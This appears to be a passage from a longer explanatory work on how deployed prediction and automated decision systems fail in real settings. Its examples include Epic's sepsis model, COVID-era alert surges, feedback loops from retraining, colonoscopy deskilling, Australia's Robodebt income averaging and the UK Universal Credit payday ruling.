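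*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 percent. The standard measure of performance is the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model scored 0.63 in Michigan, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

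At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18 percent of the total. Only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases (1,709). Alerts are most useful when staff have not yet acted, but the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Part of the difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from how Epic defined the onset of sepsis, rather than from the Michigan hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined onset by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

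The model also had the record-keeping problem, because its inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise because of that suspicion. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this input among the possible reasons for the model's poor results.

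The published totals don't show whether the Michigan result came from a change in exposure or in the conditional failure rate. A different share of sepsis patients would not by itself change the area under the curve, because the measure compares one patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. Michigan may have had more cases that are hard to recognize, which would be a change in exposure, or the model may have done worse on the same kinds of case. The designers had also prepared for sepsis, so the result doesn't by itself establish an environment-generated tail.

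Other hospitals had very different results with the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that scores in earlier validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is good. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes that the first version had fixed coefficients, so it weighted its inputs the same way everywhere. The spread must therefore come from differences in the patients, the records or the researchers' methods.

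A hospital can measure how accurately sepsis software performs on its own patients before any nurse sees an alert. The software would calculate scores in the background for a few months, and the hospital would compare them with which patients developed sepsis by its own definition. Counting cases that began in the emergency department separately from those that began on a ward would help to show whether a poor overall result came from an unusual mix of cases.

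### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the model's alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) investigated whether the number of alerts matched the nurses' reports and whether other hospitals had the same experience. They compared the three weeks before each health system's first case with the three weeks after it, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

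| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9 percent | 21 percent |

The hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients but 43 percent more alerts. The share of patients with an alert rose partly because hospitals canceled elective operations, which left fewer relatively healthy patients on the wards. Even if the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share would have risen to about 14 percent. The additional 410 alerts a day came from a real increase in patients whose scores crossed the threshold. The share generally rose at larger hospitals, while the results at smaller ones varied more.

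Exposure clearly changed, since a larger share of patients were seriously ill. Nobody knows whether the conditional failure rate changed too, because the study counted alerts without checking which were right. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt an understaffed hospital, and that the usual response to a sepsis alert assumes a bacterial infection, so it may not suit a patient with a virus.

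The pandemic was a common trigger, and it affected the nurses much as San Francisco's power cut affected Waymo's remote assistants. It is less certain that the conditions behind the failure were lasting. The virus stayed, but the combination of mass cancellations and a first wave of severe cases was temporary, much like the once-in-a-century flood. A hospital that had otherwise planned for pandemics, for instance by storing masks, could reasonably have included its alert system in the plan.

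In 2019, any hospital could have predicted the part of the rise in alerts that came from having fewer elective surgery patients. It could have taken an ordinary month of stored scores, removed those patients and recalculated the share of patients with an alert. Alert counts from the worst weeks of past flu seasons would have given a rough estimate of the rest, though probably one that was too low.

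### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a different type of model, and a hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients before using it. Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. It did better than the original at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60 percent of the sepsis cases included in the test.

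| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60 percent of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Share of sepsis cases without a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

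The model worked less well at Michigan and Oregon, which are referral centers for complicated illnesses. More of their patients develop sepsis after days on a ward, and earlier research had found such cases harder to predict than infections that began before admission. This mix of cases is a lasting feature of a hospital because it depends on which patients other doctors send there. The weaker performance looks like a difference in exposure, but confirming this would require the model's accuracy for each kind of case, which the study did not report.

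A low rate of disease can also make a good model look mediocre. At MetroHealth, the model had the best area under the curve, but only a middling share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was rarest there, at 1.8 percent of the encounters in the test. If sepsis had been as common as at Michigan, at 4.1 percent, and the model's error rates had stayed the same, nearly 40 percent of the patients it flagged would have had sepsis, about twice the actual share.

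The last row of the table comes from a gap in the model's coverage. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if complete blood count results are not yet available. This is an operating limit, and the speed of the hospital's laboratory determines how often patients fall outside it. At Emory, 10 percent of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, compared with 30 percent at Michigan.

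The study left these patients out when it calculated accuracy. If they count as missed, the threshold that catches 60 percent of the included cases catches about 42 percent of all cases at Michigan and 54 percent at Emory. Some of these patients were probably so obviously ill on arrival that an alert would have added little. Among the sepsis results, this gap still comes closest to an environment-generated tail, if Epic regarded it as minor. A hospital could estimate the size of the gap in an afternoon from the arrival times and first blood counts of last year's sepsis patients.

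When the researchers checked whether sepsis followed each score within 12 hours, they found that staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. Evaluations that use only each patient's highest score hide this burden, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* criticizes earlier research for relying on them. In a simulation, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total considerably, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate.

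### Whether local tuning is enough

Many engineers would say that these are all ordinary cases of distribution shift and can be fixed by retraining the model on local data. The best evidence for this view is the revised sepsis model, which was locally tuned and beat its predecessor everywhere. But Wong and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from tuning, because Epic had also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis it learned from, and they had no untuned copy of the new version to compare.

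Tuning also left large differences between the four sites. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 percent of its cases. Michigan can avoid that by measuring its own threshold. Such local adjustment is worthwhile, but it can't make blood counts arrive sooner. The hospital would have to change how its emergency department and laboratory work to do that.

In the Thai clinics, training the model on dim photographs might have enabled it to read some of the rejected images, those in which the important details were still visible. Beede writes that AI systems need training to handle variations such as poor lighting, as experienced clinicians do. Retraining could not have recovered details that the camera never captured or shortened the delays caused by slow connections. A new rule about who looked at rejected images spared patients unnecessary trips, though better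 lamps might have helped more than either the rule or retraining.

Tuning a model that has learned one hospital's habits can correct its predictions at a second hospital, but the model then depends on the second hospital's routine. In the example of the 4 a.m. blood test, retraining at the second hospital would correct the predicted risk from 25 percent to 2.5 percent, as supporters of tuning promise. But if the nurses later stopped the general round and tested only patients who worried them, the model would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten. Agniel and colleagues accept this dependence as a drawback of using timing at all. They recommend updating such models as routines change, and warn that a survival model built on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied it.

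COVID-19 is the hardest case for the argument because hospitals had so little time. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 percent in the week of the first case to 11, 15 and 21 percent over the next three weeks. A model tuned on 2019 records would have learned from wards full of elective patients. To tune it on the new patients, a hospital needed enough of them with known outcomes, and by then the nurses at Michigan had already asked for relief. The new records would also have been harder to learn from than those of 2019, since an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. Switching off the alerts required no data, but someone needed the authority to do it.

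## When use of a system changes the cases it meets

A sepsis alert can prompt a doctor to treat a patient who would otherwise have become much sicker. The patient's record then shows a high risk score followed by a good outcome. Records from before the launch can't contain this sequence, because nobody was receiving alerts. The developers could use records from a hospital that already has the model, but those would show how that hospital's doctors respond to it.

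The alert's effect on the records is an example of feedback. Feedback begins only when people act on the software's output, so even careful study of cases from before then won't reveal it. Power cuts and flu seasons happen whether or not anyone installs the software, so they can appear in past records.

### An alert that retraining switches off

A hypothetical hospital sees 1,000 patients of a certain type each year, and each has a 30 percent risk of getting worse without early treatment. A model trained on the hospital's old records learns this risk correctly and raises an alert whenever the predicted risk is at least 20 percent. Doctors therefore treat all of these patients early, which halves the risk, so 150 get worse instead of 300.

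The developers then retrain the model on the new year's records, in which these patients have a 15 percent risk. That figure is accurate for patients who get an alert and early treatment. But it is below the threshold, so the new model stays silent, the doctors stop treating early, and the risk returns to 30 percent. If the developers retrain every year on only the latest records, the alerts go on and off forever:

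| Year | Predicted risk | Alerts | Patients who get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | On | 150 |
| 2 | 15% | Off | 300 |
| 3 | 30% | On | 150 |
| 4 | 15% | Off | 300 |

Keeping the old records only partly helps. The model then learns an average of treated and untreated patients. That average drifts toward the 20 percent threshold, and the alerts end up off in about one year out of three.

In year 2, the model rates 1,000 of the hospital's patients as safe when they are in danger. The original model did not make this mistake about them, so a test before launch would not have found it. If the developers assumed that such patients would stay rare, this is an environment-generated tail. The retraining schedule and the doctors' habit of acting on alerts are the lasting features that produce it.

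Scotland's health service faced this risk when it updated SPARRA, a score that estimates how likely a person is to have an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Family doctors can look up the score. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) describe training its fourth version on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see scores from the third. If doctors had given extra care to patients with a certain risk factor, that factor might look harmless in the new data, and the new version would underestimate those patients' risk.

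Liley and colleagues identified this hazard but did not measure its extent. They suggest showing doctors the higher of the two versions' scores, which would make predictions slightly less accurate. In the imaginary hospital, this rule would keep the prediction at 30 percent and the alerts on. It would also keep the prediction at 30 percent if the underlying risk had fallen, for instance because every patient now received a better drug.

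### Stable models and best models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. Standard machine-learning theory assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, D. The paper replaces D with D(θ), the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ (theta), the numbers that training adjusts. In the imaginary hospital, the data show a 15 percent risk under the model that raises alerts and a 30 percent risk under the silent model.

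The theory evaluates a model by its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a case with its outcome, ℓ is the loss (a measure of how wrong the prediction was), and E means the average. Performative risk is therefore the model's average error on the cases that its use produces. It does not measure harm to patients.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data it produces better. Retraining a stable model returns the same model. The imaginary hospital has no stable model, and Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates forever between two answers. They prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if the loss function meets certain mathematical conditions and small changes in the model cause only small enough changes in the data. An alert threshold breaks the second condition, because raising a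 prediction from 19 to 21 percent changes how doctors treat every patient of that type.

Even if retraining settles on a model, that model may not have the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues demonstrate this with a weighted coin. In a version with simple numbers, the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time when the forecast is 50 percent, and each percentage point above 50 in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. A forecast of 70 percent makes the coin land heads 74 percent of the time, so retraining raises the forecast to 74, then to 74.8, and eventually it settles at 75, where it matches the coin's actual chance of heads.

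But a forecast of about 83 percent would have a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188). This forecast would be too high, since the coin would land heads only 77 percent of the time. But a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, which lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it. Retraining can't lead to this forecast, because it fits the model to the latest data without accounting for how a different model would have changed that data.

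The gap can be much larger than in this example. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove that the stable model can have the highest performative risk of any available model. They propose estimating how the data respond to different models and using that estimate to choose one. In a hospital, this could mean trying several models on real patients.

The coin example also shows why minimizing performative risk is a doubtful goal in medicine. The best forecast did better by making the outcome more extreme, and a medical model could do the same by making sick patients sicker. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build models whose predictions match the outcomes they influence, but it also questions whether such models are valuable.

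### Accurate predictions that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes how using an accurate model to allocate radiotherapy could harm patients in the last stage of cancer. In its example, a hospital has been treating everyone, but the side effects are severe, so it decides to treat only the patients predicted to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiation, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

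Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumor. Of those with slow-growing tumors, 60 survive for six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40 survive that long with treatment and 25 without. The new policy therefore leads to 15 more deaths within six months. Yet the model's area under the curve, the measure used for the sepsis models, rises from 0.60 to 0.68, because the patients it predicted would die are now more likely to do so. A hospital that monitored only this measure would conclude that the model had improved.

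The mathematical result applies under specific conditions:

- The hospital previously gave the treatment to everyone or to no one.
- It now decides by comparing the model's prediction with a threshold, and this gives two groups of patients different treatment.
- The share of patients in each group stays the same.

If the treatment helps both groups, reserving it for patients with a good outlook never lowers the area under the curve. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the policy also harms the group that loses the treatment. Hospitals usually treat some patients and not others, and they consider more than two groups, so the proof doesn't show how often a policy harms patients without lowering the area under the curve.

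The opposite can happen when using a model leads doctors to give a helpful treatment to high-risk patients who previously went without it. Those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, which makes them harder to distinguish and lowers the model's area under the curve. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for disappointing results such as those of the Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan.

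They also prove that, under the same conditions, if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, its use has not changed outcomes. A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match actual rates. In the earlier example, the 30 percent prediction would stay correct only if 30 percent of the patients still got worse after the alerts, which would mean that the early treatment had not helped.

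Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is easier, but other changes over the same period could also affect them.

A self-fulfilling prediction can also remove the evidence that would correct it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. The model puts stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure below that threshold. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital's records won't show it, because none of them receive the treatment.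 Welfare fraud models trained on past investigations have a similar gap, because their data leave out fraud in cases the agency never investigated.

### Models that spoil one another's data

Hospitals often use several models at once, and when doctors act on one model's output, they can change the data that another receives. Suppose one model warns of kidney injury and a second predicts death. The second has learned that certain blood values often precede death. If doctors respond to the kidney warnings and save some patients who have those blood values, the values become a weaker sign of death, but the second model still relies on the old pattern.

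Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the models' advice and how well the treatment worked. In the first two scenarios, they set the mortality model to catch 90 percent of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag.

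| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once after use | It lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity |
| Building a mortality model after a kidney-injury model was already in use | It lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity |
| Using both models at once | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent |

If a model had correctly left 800 of 1,000 survivors unflagged, a 39 percent loss would reduce that number to 488 and raise false alarms from 200 to 512. The lower figure, 9 percent, would raise them to 272. Both percentages come from a simulation that covered only one type of model and data. Vaid and colleagues also point out that hospitals rarely know in advance how often clinicians will follow a model or how much that will help.

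Testing each model separately would not reveal the interaction. The researchers found no updating method that worked in every case and concluded that hospitals may need to record when clinicians use a model. These records would also help with the disappearing alert, because developers could separate patients whose risk was already low from patients whose risk fell after a warning. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the researchers also advised developers to simulate their updating plan at each hospital before launch.

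Better records can help only up to a point. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a basic trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. If every high-risk patient gets an alert and early treatment, even perfect records can't show what would have happened to those patients without the treatment.

### Harder cases for the people who remain

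Automation can also change the mix of cases that people handle. Suppose a hospital department reads 10,000 scans a year, of which 500 are difficult. It buys software that handles 8,000 of the easy ones. The 500 difficult scans now make up 25 percent of the scans the doctors read, up from 5 percent.

If a department reads 10,000 scans a year, 500 of them difficult, and software takes over 8,000 of the easy ones, the doctors are left with a larger share of difficult scans. If they make mistakes on 2 percent of easy scans and 20 percent of difficult ones, their error rate rises from 2.9 to 6.5 percent, although they are as good as before. A manager might wrongly conclude that they had become careless. If the software also makes mistakes on 2 percent of its easy scans, the department still makes 290 errors a year.

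Staffing is a more serious problem. If an easy scan takes five minutes and a difficult one takes 20, the average scan used to take 5.75 minutes. A manager who used that average to plan for the remaining 2,000 scans would schedule about 192 hours of work, but the doctors would need about 292. Remote advisers for driverless cars are in a similar position, because they receive only the questions the software selects for them.

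The total number of errors will rise if the doctors also lose skill. This is usually called deskilling, which *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines as a decline in existing clinical skills because automation leaves less independent practice. If the error rate on the difficult scans kept for doctors rose from 20 to 25 percent, the department would make 25 more mistakes a year.

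### What happened to colonoscopies

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether doctors who had started using AI became worse at finding adenomas without it.

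Four Polish centers introduced the AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

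The date decided whether the AI was on, so the doctors did not receive harder patients on the days without it. The study therefore tests for a change in the doctors and does not measure the effect of a harder mix of cases. Lost practice is also an unlikely explanation, since the doctors still performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, only 18 percent fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the AI made doctors less motivated and focused when working without it, but they did not measure attention.

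The patients or the working conditions may have changed instead. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have examined each patient more quickly, but the researchers had no data on examination times. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, below the earlier rate without it. This difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it would make sense if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

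A newer study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling among 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, a rougher measure than counting confirmed adenomas.

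| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI. But the study is too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. Neither study randomly assigned exposure to AI, and the two used different AI systems. It therefore remains uncertain whether using AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy without it. In the scan example, the mix of cases gets harder because of which scans the software takes, whether or not doctors lose skill.

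### When feedback makes rare cases rarer

Feedback can also reduce the number of difficult cases. Drivers who often meet a hesitant driverless car at a narrow junction may learn to leave it more room, so standoffs become less common. A forecast based on the first month would then be too pessimistic. Or they might learn that the car always gives way and start cutting in front of it, which would make sudden braking more common.

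Using a system can make a situation more or less common, depending on how people respond. At a junction, drivers can leave room for the car, which saves everyone time, or cut in, which saves one driver time but delays the car. In medicine, the predicted event becomes rarer if doctors give high-risk patients a helpful treatment and more common if they withhold it. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that makes default more likely by charging a risky borrower more interest. They also note that predicting where crime will occur may bring police who deter it.

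Retraining can then make the model raise too few alerts or too many. The alert in the imaginary hospital disappeared because successful treatment made patients look safe. But *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research in which relying too heavily on a model's predictions led to more false alarms after the model was retrained on data it had influenced. The antibiotic orders that follow sepsis alerts could have this effect.

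A fall in bad outcomes doesn't prove that the situations leading to them have become rarer. The imaginary hospital still had 1,000 high-risk patients in the years when only 150 got worse. Likewise, if local drivers brake early to avoid a hesitant car, collisions may become rare while the car hesitates as often as ever. An engineer who counted only collisions might credit the software for the drivers' caution. The engineer could tell whether the car or the drivers had changed by counting how often the car hesitates and how often someone else has to brake for it.

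## Welfare rules that treat irregular lives as errors

Drivers can learn to leave more room for a hesitant car, but benefit claimants usually can't choose which day their employer pays them or which months they find work. If an agency's software is designed for people with a steady income, the same claimants will keep failing to fit it.

This happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, in the UK's Universal Credit, and in MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment insurance software. These systems compared records, divided totals and added up payments according to fixed rules, which didn't require machine learning. But an agency that trains a model for the same task may well use records that rules like these produced.

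### Why irregular incomes are common among claimants

People often apply for income support because their income has just fallen, so claimants are not a typical sample of workers. Suppose 10 percent of a million workers have irregular incomes. If half of them claim a benefit during the year, but only 2 percent of steady earners do, there will be 50,000 claimants with irregular incomes and 18,000 with steady ones. About 74 percent of claimants would then have irregular incomes, compared with 10 percent of all workers.

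The real figures for Australia are more extreme. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analyzed government records from 2010 to 2019 and summarized the results in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among benefit recipients who had earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, compared with about 5 percent on Newstart (then the main unemployment benefit) and 5 to 10 percent on parenting payments.

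Since 1980, Australian governments have amended social security law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Many people also receive benefits for only part of a year. Newstart had about 783,000 recipients at the start of the 2015–16 financial year, and about 500,000 people joined and 325,000 left during that year.

### How Robodebt turned a yearly total into a debt

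Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on their actual income in each fortnight. The tax office, however, receives yearly totals from employers. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used these totals to look for past overpayments. National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the calculation:

1. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, took the income that employers had reported for a person over a financial year.
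2. It divided this income evenly among the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared the average with the income the person had declared for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their income.
5. If the person didn't show this, it demanded repayment of the benefits that the averaged income would have ruled out.

A hypothetical woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of Australia's financial year, and nothing from January to June. Her yearly income is A$26,000. She claims a benefit only in the second half and correctly declares that she is earning nothing. A simplified version of the benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

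| While she is claiming | Using her actual income | Using her averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |

She received A$6,500, so averaging gives her a debt of A$5,850 when she actually owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435.

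The errors in the two halves of the year don't cancel out. Averaging understates her income from July to December, but she received no benefit then, so that error doesn't reduce her debt.

If the woman's employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, the software could have spread her wages over those 13 fortnights and found no debt. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, investigated the scheme and reported in 2023. According to its overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the software often used employers' dates, but employers didn't have to be more precise than the financial year. Even correct start and end dates would have left her with a false debt if she had worked every second fortnight.

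Deanna Amato's case resembled the first version of this example. She worked full-time for six months, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. The department averaged her earnings over the whole year. Her court challenge in 2019 led the government to concede that averaged income alone could not prove a debt.

### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, the department also compared its records with the tax office's, but it used a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details of individual payments.

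Robodebt reversed the burden of proof, so that recipients had to disprove the debt. The reviews went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help. The department left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to make people respond online. Some recipients truthfully confirmed their yearly earnings there, without any warning that the department would average the figure and use it to raise debts against them.

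The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

An internal legal opinion defended averaging "as a last resort" for people who had been given a chance to provide their income details but had not. In the 2015 pilots, however, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the commission concluded that if the full scheme had the same results, 60 percent of its planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. By January 27, 2017, averaging had produced debts for most people who had gone through the online system (99,404 people, or 76 percent).

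### Warnings and compensation

Officials had received warnings before the launch. In late 2014, lawyers at the policy department, the Department of Social Services, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

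Staff and welfare groups later gave warnings, as did tribunal members, who overturned individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, and the department corrected those cases but kept using the method. The department didn't stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, after the government's most senior legal adviser had rejected the practice.

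The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, the anti-corruption commission found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal, and in 2017 the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation cannot be used in criminal proceedings.

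The government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. A first class action settlement distributed about A$112 million more in 2022, but about 45 percent of recipients got less than A$100, according to SBS News. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS News reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out to an average of A$3,800 each. The law firm running the settlement expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

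Irregular incomes among claimants clearly have lasting causes, and they were far more common than income averaging allowed for. The scheme's designers may not have considered them rare, since their own lawyers had pointed out that the law depended on fortnightly income. But in practice the scheme treated irregular income as the exception, because it took income to be steady unless the recipient proved otherwise. This was not an innocent oversight. Officials were determined to find savings, and better statistics might not have stopped them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind such measures and the data they rely on, which would at least let outsiders check them.

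### A payday moved by a weekend

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, including many who have jobs. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates it for monthly assessment periods, which start on the day of the month when the person first became entitled. Employers report wages to the tax authority as they pay them, and the software reduces each period's award according to the wages received in that period. Parents and people with a limited ability to work can earn a certain amount, called a work allowance, before the reductions start. At the time of the case below, each pound above the allowance reduced the award by 63 pence.

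Problems arise when payday falls close to the boundary between two assessment periods. Suppose a person's payday and the first day of their assessment period are both the last day of the month. When that day is on a weekend or a bank holiday, the employer pays early, and the wage falls into the previous period. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal worked through the calendar for 2018. The period that began on February 28 contained the February and March wages, because the employer paid the March wage on March 29, before the Easter weekend. The next period contained no wage. Of the year's 12 periods, three contained two wages, four contained none, and five contained one.

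A double wage reduces the award for one period, and a missing wage raises it for another, but these changes don't cancel out. For someone who earns £800 a month and has the 2018 allowance of £192, the reductions over two periods are:

one wage in each period: 2 × 0.63 × (800 − 192) = £766

two wages, then none: 0.63 × (1,600 − 192) = £887

The person loses £121 because the second period has no wages to use the allowance on. Four empty periods in a year would cost £484, close to the £500 that Danielle Johnson, one of the four single mothers who brought the case, said she lost over a year.

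The swings also made budgeting very difficult. Claire Woods received £64 in one month and well over £1,000 in others. She was reluctant to take a promotion because being paid the higher wage twice in one assessment period would have left her with no award. Her sister, whose assessment period ran from the 15th of the month, didn't have this problem.

Claimants had no practical way to avoid this, because an assessment period kept its dates unless the person stopped claiming for more than six months, and employers would not run a separate payroll for a few employees. The overlap was also more common than chance would suggest. The court heard that the last working day of the month is by far the most common monthly payday, and that many people claim near the end of a month because jobs and contracts often end then.

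### The department's defense and the ruling

The department accepted that the effect on these women was arbitrary and served no policy purpose. It argued that assessment periods were never meant to match calendar months, that such a large system needs clear dividing lines, and that an exception would undermine automation. Its witnesses estimated that changing the software would cost at least £7.35 million, and one said a new calculator would cost hundreds of millions. The objection to manual work was reasonable, because correcting a case by hand would take about an hour and a half, and doing so once for each of 85,000 claimants would take about 127,500 hours.

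A lower court had held that the regulations already required an adjustment. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because that reading would have forced officials to work out which period every bonus, commission or advance belonged to. But it unanimously ruled that failing to add an exception for this one problem was irrational. Lady Justice Rose reasoned that the problem affected many people for as long as they claimed, and that it discouraged work, which the benefit was supposed to encourage. It was also predictable, since anyone can look up which paydays will fall on a weekend. She didn't accept that programmers couldn't make the software recognize two similar wages and move the second to the next period.

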